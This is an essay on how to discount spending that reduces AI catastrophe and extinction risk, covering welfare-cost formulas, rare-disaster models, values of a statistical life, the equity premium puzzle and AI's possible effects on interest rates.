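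The probability of a disaster and the effect of spending are the two numbers that matter most, and they are also the least certain. Barro's data included no environmental disasters from which to estimate their probability, and he said he could not judge whether his assumptions about the effect of spending were too high or too low. Estimates for AI mitigation have the same problem, and the record is even shorter.

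Martin and Pindyck avoid choosing a discount rate by asking what share of consumption people would give up forever to eliminate a type of catastrophe. In their model, catastrophes happen at random and can recur, and each one permanently reduces consumption. If p is the yearly probability, the share is

w = 1 − (1 − L/D)^(1/(γ−1))

where L = p[(1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1] and D = δ + (γ − 1)g

L measures the harm from catastrophes, and D measures how quickly the value of future consumption in a growing economy shrinks with time. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying 40 percent of consumption. With γ of 4, δ of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, people would give up about 22 percent of their consumption to eliminate this risk.

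The answer is also 22 percent with a γ of 2, although a unit of consumption after the disaster is then only 2.8 times as valuable, instead of 7.7 times. It is 20 percent with a γ of 3 and 29 percent with a γ of 5. As in the usual climate models, a higher γ raises both the value of insurance and the discount on benefits to richer descendants, and at moderate values these effects nearly cancel. Barro avoids tying the two effects together by using Epstein-Zin preferences. By a γ of 6, the harm term L exceeds D and the formula breaks down, so it is unreliable for people who are very averse to risk.

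When γ is above 1, other dangers raise the value of preventing an AI disaster. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, γ is 2 and a catastrophe is certain to halve consumption at some future date. People would give up 33 percent of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If a second such catastrophe is coming, they would give up 40 percent to avert the first, because they expect to be poorer and so value the consumption saved more.

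If the second danger is independent of AI, the higher value comes without a lower beta. The danger makes all consumption at that date more valuable, including the payment on a safe bond, so the risk-free rate and the rate for AI mitigation fall together and the gap between them stays the same. The gap would widen if AI disasters tended to happen when other things were going wrong, for example if a war made both an attack on the power grid and a famine more likely.

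The same example shows that separate valuations can't simply be added up. When both catastrophes are coming, people would give up 40 percent of consumption to avert either one, but only 60 percent to avert both. If averting each cost 35 percent, each project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society would do best to avert only one. A programme of AI safety research is far too small to create this problem by itself, but many small projects together can. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of independent catastrophes. Averting each one would cost 1.5 percent of consumption, and people would pay 2 percent to avert it. With a γ of 2, society should avert only 17 of them.

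### Whose consumption defines beta

All these calculations treat the population as one consumer. If AI makes some people much richer and others poorer, the same project can be insurance for one group while adding to another group's financial risk.

In Chen's model, the breakthrough makes the economy 50 percent richer but the typical household 25 percent poorer. With Chen's γ of 4, an extra unit of consumption becomes 1/0.75⁴, or 3.2, times as valuable to that household. Using total consumption instead would give 1/1.5⁴, or 0.2. For a benefit that arrives ten years from now, and only if the breakthrough has happened, this 16-fold difference changes the discount rate by about 28 percentage points a year. The choice of consumption measure also reverses the sign of beta, because the project delivers its benefit when the economy is rich but the household is poor.

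Financial markets would normally close much of this gap. Households that feared the breakthrough would buy claims on the companies that stood to gain from it. The owners would be willing to sell because a breakthrough would make them so rich that an extra dollar would mean little to them. Without barriers, this trade would continue until both groups' consumption rose and fell in proportion. Total consumption would then give the right discount rate for everyone.

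In Chen's model the trade cannot happen, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI capital privately. Some of the companies that will take over people's work may not exist yet. Chen's model builds on *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, in which Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas called the resulting danger "displacement risk". Innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and the value of older workers' skills, and people cannot share this risk with generations that have not yet entered the market. The economists estimated the size of this risk from differences in consumption between age groups and found support for their model.

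Owning shares in innovative companies does not fully solve the problem, because part of the gain goes to the innovators themselves, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have not yet had (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018, *Left Behind*). In such an economy, models that treat everyone as a single average consumer fail to explain why some shares earn more than others.

Publicly traded AI shares are still a partial hedge in Chen's model, which raises their price. The breakthrough multiplies the dividends of AI companies by 3.2 and those of other companies by only 1.2, at a time when households value each dollar 3.2 times as much. If the breakthrough has a 0.5 percent chance each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 15.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 11.1 times theirs. At a 1 percent chance, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. If households could also buy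 the private capital, most of this difference would disappear.

The pricing mechanism does not rely on the incorrect proposition in Chen's AI-written paper, and the standard equation for share prices also gives the figure of 13.3. It is less clear whether the mechanism explains real share prices. AI companies may be expensive simply because investors expect their profits to grow, and according to the paper, its comparison of the NASDAQ with the S&P 500 partly reflects earnings.

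Households also differ in how AI affects them. AI risk affects both people's investments and their earning power, and the two effects may partly offset each other, according to *A simple point about diversification* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. This offset helps only people who have investments. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI may be dangerous for younger workers because it threatens their jobs, but very good for older investors if it keeps share prices rising. A project that pays off after an AI boom could therefore have a negative beta for a young worker with no investments and a positive one for a retired shareholder.

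Economists have already adjusted discount rates for a milder version of this problem. *Discounting and the representative median agent* (Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfield, 2017) replaces average income in the Ramsey rule with median income. This lowers the rate for Britain and the United States by 1 percentage point if aversion to inequality is 2, and by a quarter of a point if it is 1. The adjustment is small because median and average incomes have grown at fairly similar rates, whereas in Chen's example they move in opposite directions.

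van der Ploeg, Groom and Emmerling (2023), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality and Economic Uncertainty*, combine inequality with uncertain growth and rare disasters. They find that the harm from a ton of carbon is worth less if growth reduces inequality. If AI growth increases inequality, the same reasoning would raise the value of preventing harm that comes with it.

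The most defensible choice is to value a benefit using the consumption of the people who receive it. Suppose households start with 70 percent of all consumption, as in some of Chen's examples. The owners' consumption then more than triples after the breakthrough, and an extra unit is worth less than 1 percent as much to them as before. If 70 percent of a project's benefit goes to households and the rest to owners, each unit is worth about 2.2 times as much as a unit today, provided a dollar today counts equally for both groups. Using total consumption instead gives 0.2. Ordinary households would bear most of the losses from an epidemic or a failed power grid, going without food, heat and work, so their consumption is the better measure for such disasters.

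The choice matters most when a disaster follows a breakthrough. If everyone lost 40 percent of their consumption after Chen's breakthrough, total consumption would be only 10 percent below its original level, and an extra unit of consumption would appear to be worth 1.5 times as much as before. But the typical household's consumption would be 55 percent below its original level, and an extra unit would be worth 24 times as much to that household as before.

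## Human extinction and the limits of market prices

The more a survivable catastrophe destroys, the more each remaining unit of consumption is worth. With γ of 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much after a 90 percent loss, and 10,000 times as much after a 99 percent loss. After extinction, however, emergency food stores would be worthless because nobody would be left to eat the food, even though treating extinction as a 100 percent loss would imply that they were infinitely valuable.

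The stochastic discount factor is zero in any future where humans are extinct. A bond payment might still be due in such a future, but no one would be there to collect it, so investors today would pay nothing for it.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, distinguishes extinction from survivable disasters by including a survival term in the sum of future wellbeing. The term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A survivable disaster lowers consumption for a time but leaves the term at 1, whereas extinction removes all later wellbeing from the sum.

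A model that includes extinction also needs a value for being dead. When γ is above 1, the usual formula for wellbeing, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), is always negative and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. For this reason Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, do not treat the dead as people who consume nothing. Giving death a value of zero doesn't work by itself either, because zero is better than any negative number. Jones gives death a value of zero but adds a constant, ū, to the wellbeing of the living:

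u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ − 1)

The constant ū makes life better than death at ordinary levels of consumption. It is also the upper limit on a person's wellbeing per year, however much they consume.

### What asset prices leave out

Because no asset has value after extinction, the risk of extinction affects the prices of all assets in the same way. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove this for any two assets that pay at the same date. If the assets pay Y and Z, and M is the stochastic discount factor, the ratio of their prices is

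E[MY] / E[MZ] = E[MY | M > 0] / E[MZ | M > 0]

The right-hand side includes only futures in which M is above zero, meaning people survive and still value extra consumption. In a paper mainly about how bond yields move when companies release new AI models, Andrews and Farboodi point out that M could also be zero if AI made everything so abundant that nobody wanted more.

Suppose a bond and a share will both pay out in ten years, and investors believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction before then. If the danger is unrelated to economic growth, both assets lose 10 percent of their value. Investors who survive earn about 1 percentage point more a year on both, so the gap between the two returns stays the same. The historical gap of 6 points therefore does not directly measure how likely extinction is or how much people would pay to prevent it.

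Extinction risk can still change the ratio indirectly if the risk is higher in some economic futures than in others. In the earlier two-state example, consumption grows at either 2 or 10 percent a year for ten years, and a share that pays in proportion to consumption is worth 1.47 times as much as a bond. If there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the slow future and a 40 percent chance in the fast one, the ratio falls to 1.40. The ratio would also be 1.40 if extinction were impossible and investors gave the fast future a 40 percent chance instead of 50, so an economist who saw only the two prices could not tell these cases apart.

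In a survivable disaster, unlike in extinction, assets still pay while people are poor. Investors will accept a lower return on a bond that pays in those conditions, so the risk of such a disaster can widen the gap between safe and equity returns.

### The value of continuing to live

Preventing extinction doesn't deliver goods to impoverished survivors. Its benefit is that people go on living, probably with about as much to consume as they would have had without the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, measures the benefit as

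(reduction in the probability of extinction) × V/u′(c)

V is the wellbeing that people would get from the rest of the future. Dividing it by the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), converts it into goods. Economists take V/u′(c) from the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. US agencies use about $10 million. At that value, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 to each person.

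This benefit rises quickly with consumption because it is measured in goods. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ to 2, this implies a ū of 7, so wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 6.5, or about 8 percent. But an extra unit of consumption then adds only a quarter as much wellbeing as before, so the amount of goods people would give up for a year of life rises from 6 to 26.

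As people get richer, the value of a year of life in goods therefore grows roughly as c^γ. Its exact elasticity with respect to consumption is

γ + 1/v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With γ of 2 and v of 6, this is 2.17, and it approaches 2 as v rises. For the whole of an endless future with 2 percent growth and δ of 1 percent, the elasticity is already down to 2.05.

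A project that reduces extinction risk by the same amount in every economic future therefore has a beta close to γ. If γ is 2, that is about twice the beta of a share. Spending against a survivable catastrophe, by contrast, can have a negative beta. Financially, preventing extinction is the opposite of insurance, because people would pay most for it when they are rich.

### Why growth and risk cancel

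A beta of 2 would normally mean heavy discounting, but a benefit with a high beta also grows quickly. Setting β equal to γ in the formula that Dietz and colleagues give for present value makes the two effects cancel:

growth rate of the expected benefit = γμ + 0.5γ²σ²

discount rate = δ + γμ + 0.5γ²σ²

present value = e^(−δt)

This result does not appear in their paper, but it follows directly from their published formula. With γ of 2, δ of 1 percent, average growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 4 percent, the discount rate is 5.32 percent. The expected benefit grows by 4.32 percent a year, so its present value falls by only 1 percent for each year of delay. An analyst who used the right discount rate but left out the benefit's growth would undervalue preventing extinction a century from now by a factor of about 75.

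This is because dividing V by marginal utility converts wellbeing into goods, and multiplying by the same marginal utility in the stochastic discount factor converts them back. This leaves only wellbeing, discounted at the rate of pure time preference. The table shows these steps for one year of life in the two-state example, with consumption today equal to 1.

| | Slow future | Fast future |
|---|---|---|
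| Consumption after ten years | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| Value of a year of life then, in goods | 9.2 | 49.0 |
| Value today of one unit of those goods | 0.607 | 0.122 |
| Value today of the year of life | 5.6 | 6.0 |

A year of life is worth over five times as many goods in the fast future as in the slow one, but its present value is almost the same in both.

It therefore matters much less for extinction whether AI risk is higher when growth is faster. For a small disaster that destroys a fixed amount of consumption, making the risk four times as high in the fast future, with the average risk unchanged, reduced the value of mitigation by 40 percent. For extinction, the same change raises the value by about 2 percent. A project's value depends on how much it reduces the average probability of extinction, and hardly at all on whether it does so in rich or poor futures.

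Taking the risk premium from markets would hide this. At historical returns, a beta of 2 gives a discount rate of 1 + 2 × 6 = 13 percent. Subtracting 4.3 points for the growth of the benefit leaves 8.7 percent a year. At that rate, preventing extinction a century from now is worth less than 1/5,000 as much as preventing it today.

But that calculation combines a premium from real markets with a growth rate from a model in which consumption hardly varies. If shares earn a high premium because an extra dollar is extremely valuable in some rare, terrible futures, people in those futures would also give up very few dollars for safety. The high value of each dollar and the small number of dollars would cancel there too. This cancellation requires the premium to reflect the marginal utility of the people whose lives are at stake, but it does not require consumption to be lognormal.

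### When the cancellation fails

The result depends on V being nearly the same in rich and poor futures. This is a reasonable approximation when γ is well above 1, because wellbeing is then close to its ceiling. Jones illustrates the effect of this ceiling by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept in return for faster growth. With γ of 2, the maximum is 4.9 percent for consumption growth of 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption immediately.

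When γ is 1, wellbeing is ū plus the logarithm of consumption, so it has no ceiling. Discounting by e^(−δt) then undervalues preventing extinction, but the error is small at ordinary growth rates. After a century of 2 percent growth, a year of life would provide a third more wellbeing than today, so preventing extinction at that date would be worth a third more than e^(−δt) implies. The error can be enormous if growth is very rapid. Jones finds that society should accept a 93 percent risk of extinction for immediate infinite consumption if γ is just above 1, and any risk short of certainty if γ is exactly 1, which he considers unappealing.

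If γ is below 1, wellbeing eventually grows as a power of consumption. With γ of 0.5 and consumption growth of 2 percent a year, wellbeing would grow by about 1 percent a year in the long run, so the value of preventing extinction would fall by δ minus 1 percent a year.

V also has no upper limit if the number of people keeps growing and every life counts. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the effective discount rate is again δ minus 1 percent. If δ is at or below the population growth rate, the value of an endless future is infinite and the formula gives no usable answer.

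AI could also affect wellbeing without changing consumption. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly risk of death from 1 to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. In his baseline, this raises the ceiling on total wellbeing by a third. With γ of 2, the extinction risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Survival may therefore be worth much more in futures where AI succeeds. If the danger is also greatest in those futures, multiplying the average risk by the average V undervalues prevention. If AI instead left people rich but miserable, the same calculation would overvalue prevention.

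### Inferring δ from each return

Even if growth and systematic risk cancel, the choice between safe and equity returns still matters if an economist infers δ from markets. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives δ = r − γg. With γ of 2 and growth of 2 percent, the economist subtracts 4 percentage points from whichever return seems appropriate.

| Return used | Implied δ | Weight on wellbeing in 10 years | Weight on wellbeing in 100 years |
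|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (historical shares) | 3.0% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 4.6% (current forecast for shares) | 0.6% | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 3% (current safe yield) | −1.0% | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 1% (historical safe debt) | −3.0% | 1.35 | 20 |

The two historical returns give weights on wellbeing a century away that differ by a factor of 400, just as the present values of an ordinary payment do. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, which he did not take from a market return, gives a weight of 0.90.

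A δ of −3 percent implies that the wellbeing of people a century from now matters 20 times as much as our own, which hardly anyone believes. It would also make an endless future infinitely valuable. And it cannot explain how people save. In the family model that Weitzman used against Stern, a family with a return of 1 percent and a δ of −3 percent would have to save twice its income, compared with 29 percent of its income if the return were 7 percent and δ were 3 percent.

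The number is negative because the calculation leaves out risk. People accept low returns on government debt partly because it pays in bad times, but under the Ramsey rule a low safe return implies extreme patience.

Ordinary fluctuations in growth explain very little of this. A standard deviation of 4 percent raises the implied δ only from −3 to −2.7 percent. Survivable disasters could explain more. If γ is 2, a 1 percent yearly chance of losing 40 percent of consumption lowers the safe return by about 1.8 points, so allowing for it would raise the implied δ by the same amount.

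A δ of 3 percent is positive but not necessarily right, because deriving it means attributing the whole return on shares to growth and impatience, and none of it to the risk of holding them. Many people own both shares and bonds, and they cannot have a δ of both 3 and −3 percent. A model that explained both returns would give a single δ, which the simple model with γ of 2 cannot do.

That δ would include the risk of extinction as investors see it, because this risk adds directly to the rate at which people discount the future, as *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows.

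### Values of a statistical life already include discounting

One reply is that nobody needs to infer δ from financial markets to value the lives of people alive today. The $10 million value of a statistical life covers all of a person's remaining years. When people decide how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job, they have already discounted those years as they see fit. Discounting the years again would count their impatience twice.

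Jones (2025) uses the value in this way, starting with $10 million for an American with about 40 years left to live, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person. If the danger is ten years away, only the last 30 of those years are at stake, so he reduces the value to $7.5 million. He then discounts for the ten-year wait at about 1 percent a year, which leaves about 120 times yearly consumption. He assumes this rate rather than estimating the one implicit in the $10 million.

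The total would not have changed much if he had used either historical return. If each of the 40 years provides the same wellbeing and their combined value stays at 180 times yearly consumption, the last 30 years are worth about 113 times yearly consumption when δ is 3 percent and about 153 times when δ is −3 percent. The second figure is only 1.35 times the first because a lower δ also reduces the value each year must have for the total to be $10 million. The choice between the two returns therefore hardly matters for someone who counts only people alive today and expects the danger within a decade.

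It matters a great deal for people not yet born, because nobody can observe what they would pay to exist. Leigh points out in a lecture for the Australian Treasury that discounting lives at 5 percent makes one person today worth more than 8 billion people five hundred years from now. Five percent is an ordinary rate for consumption, but part of it reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, which is no reason to value their lives less. When the cancellation holds, the right rate for lives is δ. But a δ of 3 percent makes one life today worth more than 3 million lives in five hundred years, and a δ of −3 percent makes one life in five hundred years worth more than 3 million today.

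The value of a statistical life is also a limited measure for people alive today. Martin and Pindyck stress that it applies to small changes in risk, and that people would pay much more than this value to avoid certain death. Multiplied by a country's whole population, it can easily exceed the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. It is therefore suitable for valuing a research programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, but not for pricing extinction itself. It also measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, which may not include what they would pay for humanity to continue.

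### How those values rise with income

If preventing extinction has a beta close to γ, the value of a statistical life should rise more than in proportion to income whenever γ is above 1. Most evidence suggests a slower rise. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* combines 276 studies from 49 countries and finds that most estimates are 1 or slightly higher, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5.

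Most of these estimates compare richer and poorer people, or richer and poorer countries, at about the same time. Discounting instead requires knowing how the value of a statistical life changes as a whole society gets richer, which few studies have examined. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reports that this value grew fivefold in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and output per person grew about two and a half times. Attributing the whole change to income gives an elasticity between about 2 and 5.

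However, workers choose their jobs, and those who demand more money to accept danger tend to take safer work. When Hammitt and colleagues corrected for this, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They also cite a study of American workers from 1940 to 1980 that implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2, but it has the same problem. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016, which do not depend on job choice, imply an elasticity of 3. The OECD also finds a higher elasticity over time within countries, but its confidence interval, from about −1.5 to 4.8, is too wide to rule out most theories.

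An elasticity of 1 is hard to reconcile with a γ of 2, because together they would mean that the wellbeing people get from staying alive halves whenever their consumption doubles. With a δ of 1 percent and the growth figures used above, preventing extinction a century from now would also be worth only about a seventh of what the cancellation implies.

γ may also be lower. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, an elasticity of 1 implies a γ of about 0.83. The implied δ would then be 5.3 percent based on the historical return on shares and −0.7 percent based on the safe return. The two would still be 6 percentage points apart, because changing γ moves both by the same amount.

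The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use an elasticity of 1. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, so does the value of a statistical life, which the analyst then discounts at the rate in national guidelines. At 7 percent, a life saved a century from now would be worth less than a hundredth as much as one saved today, while at 1 percent it would be worth 2.7 times as much.

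## Why equity returns exceed safe returns, and how AI could change the gap

Standard theory predicts that shares return only a fraction of a percentage point more than safe debt, but the historical difference is about 6 points. Economists have several explanations for the rest, and each has different implications for reducing AI catastrophe risk.

### The equity premium puzzle

Weitzman illustrated the problem by adding a fourth two to his trio. He set the standard deviation of consumption growth, σ, at 2 percent, alongside δ of 2 percent, γ of 2 and average growth of 2 percent. The formulas for the risk-free rate and the risk premium then give

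risk-free rate = 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 2² × 0.02² = 5.9%

risk premium = 2 × 0.02² = 0.08 percentage points

Shares should therefore return 6.0 percent, close to the historical 7 percent. But safe debt should return 5.9 percent instead of the historical 1 percent, and the predicted premium is only about a seventy-fifth of the actual one.

Other values of δ and γ can match both returns, but they are absurd. Weitzman found that γ would have to be about 150 and δ about 151 percent a year. Someone with a γ of 150 would give up 9.6 percent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for someone with a γ of 2. A δ of 151 percent means that wellbeing a year from now counts less than a quarter as much as wellbeing today.

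The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to the equity premium puzzle in 1985. They found that the premium could be at most 0.4 percentage points in the kind of economy they studied, according to *Solving the Equity Risk Premium Puzzle* (2016).

How much beta matters depends on how the equity premium puzzle is resolved. Dietz and colleagues put the American risk-free rate over the last 150 years at 1.6 percent and the equity premium at 4.8 percentage points, which gives a project with a beta of 2 a discount rate of 11.2 percent. If the premium is instead calculated from their formula, with a γ of 2 and a σ of 4 percent, the rate is only 2.2 percent. Raising beta from 0 to 2 divides the present value of a benefit a century away by almost 15,000 at the market premium, but by only 1.9 at the formula's premium.

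According to Weitzman, economists who trust the four twos can discount at about 6 percent and ignore beta, but those who trust market returns have to estimate beta, because the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent depending on its value. Most descriptive economists use market returns, but their rule, r = rf + βπ, comes from the same theory that fails to predict the equity premium, π. Whether the rule still works with the premium observed in the market depends on why that premium is so large.

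### Fear of rare disasters

One explanation is that investors fear wars and depressions much more than ordinary recessions. Thomas Rietz proposed this in 1988, and Barro developed it from 2006 using the international record of economic disasters. In his model, a disaster has a yearly probability p and destroys a share b of consumption. The premium on a claim to the whole economy is

π = γσ² + p × E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]

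The first term is the small premium from the standard model. The second multiplies the share that investors lose in a disaster by the increase in the value of each remaining unit. The table shows how much a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster adds to the premium, using Barro's γ of 3.3.

| Loss of consumption | Value of a unit afterwards | Addition to the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.04 points |
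| 21% | 2.2 | 0.25 points |
| 40% | 5.4 | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 20.6 | 11.7 points |

Barro puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 4 percent. If every disaster destroyed 21 percent of consumption, the historical average, the equity premium would be only about 1 percentage point. He gets a premium of about 5 points because a few disasters were much larger. The explanation therefore depends heavily on what happened to a small number of countries during the world wars.

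If Barro is right, a project's discount rate depends on its beta in disasters. Suppose for simplicity that every disaster destroys 36 percent of consumption, an assumption that also produces a premium of about 5 points. A project whose benefit falls by 36 percent in a disaster then has a discount rate about 5 points above the safe rate. If the benefit doesn't change in a disaster, the discount rate is roughly the safe rate, even if the benefit rises and falls with the economy in ordinary years. If the benefit rises by 36 percent in a disaster, the discount rate is about 5 points below the safe rate, or −4 percent at historical returns.

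A beta estimated from ordinary fluctuations, as in the climate simulations or the comparison of AI progress with share prices, could therefore be misleading.

The historical equity premium is a reward for exposure to wars and depressions, and most AI mitigation would not be especially valuable in either. Manual backup controls for a power grid, for example, would be valuable after an AI attack but almost useless in a banking crisis. An analyst therefore can't derive their discount rate from equity returns by assigning the controls a beta of −1. The analyst has to estimate how far an AI attack would reduce people's consumption and use the stochastic discount factor for that state. Barro's work suggests a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) between 3 and 3.5, which makes insurance considerably more valuable than a γ of 2 does.

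Barro uses the same model to calculate how much to spend on preventing environmental disasters, which in one case is 4.2 percent of GDP. If disasters were a tenth larger, the best level of spending would be 5.4 percent. Lowering the model's time preference parameter from 4.4 to 3 percent raises the best level to 6.3 percent. People's willingness to move consumption between years, which Barro separates from their dislike of risk, makes little difference.

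More effective protection can justify a smaller budget. If the first 1 percent of GDP spent cut the probability of an environmental disaster by about 39 percent instead of 18 percent, the best level of spending would fall from 4.2 to 3.5 percent of GDP, because less money would remove most of the danger. Society would still gain more from the more effective programme, and would give up 6 percent of GDP to have it, compared with 2.4 percent for the less effective one.

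Barro assumes that environmental disasters have a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and their absence from his data doesn't rule this out. If such disasters would strike all countries at once, his data amount to a single 142-year record, and the chance of seeing none would be 24 percent. The absence of past AI disasters is even weaker evidence of low risk, because AI systems capable of causing one did not exist for most of those years.

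The model can also be used to estimate roughly what investors fear now. With a γ of 3.3, a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI disaster that destroyed 40 percent of consumption would add 1.8 points to the premium. The current gap between the forecast return on shares and the yield on thirty-year inflation-protected bonds is only about 2 points, and it also has to compensate investors for the risk of wars and depressions. Investors therefore probably think the yearly chance of such a disaster is below 1 percent, or expect shares to hold up better than the rest of the economy. This is weak evidence, since the forecast return on shares could easily be wrong by a point or two.

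### Disasters nobody can count

Barro uses past disasters to estimate the danger, but Weitzman thought the worst events were too rare for anyone to learn their probabilities, however long the record.

He assumed that growth is normally distributed but that people must estimate its mean and standard deviation from a limited number of observations. To allow for errors in those estimates, they should use a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but gives extreme events a higher probability. Growth four standard deviations below average has a probability of about 1 in 30,000 under a normal distribution. Under the Student-t distribution for someone with only eleven observations, it is dozens of times as likely.

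The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With the Student-t distribution, this value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit is infinite. People would pay any price for a truly safe asset, so the risk-free rate would have no lower limit and the equity premium no upper limit. The puzzle would then be why the premium is only 6 percentage points.

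Weitzman (2012), in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, assumes a distribution between the normal and the Student-t, chosen so that the model produces a risk-free rate of exactly 1 percent and an equity return of exactly 7 percent. He then distinguishes tail-hedged projects, whose expected benefit stays above zero as consumption approaches zero, from tail-exposed projects, whose expected benefit disappears. If a tail-exposed project's benefit has a constant positive elasticity to consumption, its discount rate is the same at every horizon. For a tail-hedged project that is partly linked to the economy, he derives his averaging rule, under which the rate declines towards the risk-free rate as the horizon lengthens. If the benefit is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with consumption, the rate never exceeds the risk-free rate.

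Weitzman considered cuts in carbon emissions tail-hedged because their benefits are greatest when climate damage is worst. AI mitigation is harder to classify. Stored food would still help people after a very severe disaster if it survived. Research on controlling AI, however, might reduce the harm from moderate failures but not from the worst ones, which could happen because the controls had failed. Such research would insure against a 20 percent loss but still be tail-exposed.

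Weitzman's argument gives an infinite value only if the value people place on an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as they approach destitution. Any ceiling on that value makes the result finite, but dependent on where the ceiling is. In his 2012 model, Weitzman avoids the infinity by choosing the tail to fit the safe and equity returns. The model therefore shows that fear of unknown disasters could explain the premium, but not how large those disasters are or how much protection against them is worth. Barro's version is more useful for valuing a particular project, even though it relies on a record of past disasters that may leave out the worst cases.

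### Convenience and borrowed money

Government debt may also have a low return for reasons unrelated to disasters. Investors can sell Treasury bills almost immediately, lenders accept them as collateral, and banks hold them to satisfy regulators. Because of these conveniences, investors accept a lower return than they would on an equally safe asset without them. Economists call the difference a convenience yield.

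A mitigation project has none of these conveniences. For example, it can't serve as collateral for a loan. Even if its benefit has a beta of 0, its discount rate should therefore be the Treasury return plus the convenience yield. If this yield accounted for 1 percentage point of the historical gap, the rate for a beta of 0 would be 2 percent instead of 1, and the true risk premium would be 5 points instead of 6. A benefit with a beta of 0 a century away would then be worth 0.14 of its future amount, compared with 0.37 at 1 percent.

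Corporate borrowing also widens the gap, by raising equity returns. If a company has financed half its assets with debt, a 10 percent fall in the value of those assets reduces the value of its shares by 20 percent. The shares are riskier than the assets, so their return overstates the return investors require from the economy as a whole. Barro's premium of about 5 points already excludes this effect. Gollier, whose model also relies on rare disasters, uses a premium of only 2.2 points for a claim on GDP, based on an estimate by Hanno Lustig and others.

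A project that moves one for one with the economy has a discount rate of 3.2 percent if the premium is 2.2 points and the safe rate is 1 percent. At that rate, a benefit a century away is worth about 45 times as much as at 7 percent. An analyst who has estimated a project's consumption beta should multiply it by the premium on a claim to the economy. The return on shares is a poor proxy for the return on that claim.

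### Would advanced AI raise interest rates?

All these explanations start from historical returns. Advanced AI could make those returns a poor guide by changing how fast people's consumption grows, how long they expect to live, or who owns the economy's wealth.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of such AI should raise real interest rates, whether investors expect it to push growth above 30 percent a year or to cause human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them, so borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savings. With a γ of 2 and a δ of 1 percent, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 61 percent a year if annual growth of 30 percent is certain. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds about 1 percentage point.

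In data on inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields gave similar results in 89 countries. This evidence supports a link between growth expectations and interest rates, but only for ordinary differences in growth. An increase in growth to 30 percent would be far outside the data.

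One objection is that AI might bring new goods that people very much want. An extra dollar would then lose less of its value as people got richer, so they would have more reason to save. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* treats this as a weakness in the argument but not a refutation. In the past, new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption without stopping it.

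If Chow and his co-authors are right, 1 percent is much too low a safe rate for a world that expects advanced AI. Their argument implies less about the choice between safe and equity returns. Raising both rates by 5 points would reduce the value of every distant benefit, but it would not change the ratio between the value of a project with a beta of 0 and that of one with a beta of 1. Only a change in the gap between the rates would do that. Chow and his co-authors consider AI's effect on share prices ambiguous, because faster growth would raise companies' profits but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits. Current yields may already reflect some of these expectations, so an analyst who adjusts them for AI could count the same effect twice.

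Caleb Maresca of New York University gets a very different result in a 2026 paper. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his main case, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

In Maresca's model, as Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the difference arises because AI can shift wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets, and AI may also make their work less valuable. Their consumption can fall while total consumption rises, so they want to save more.

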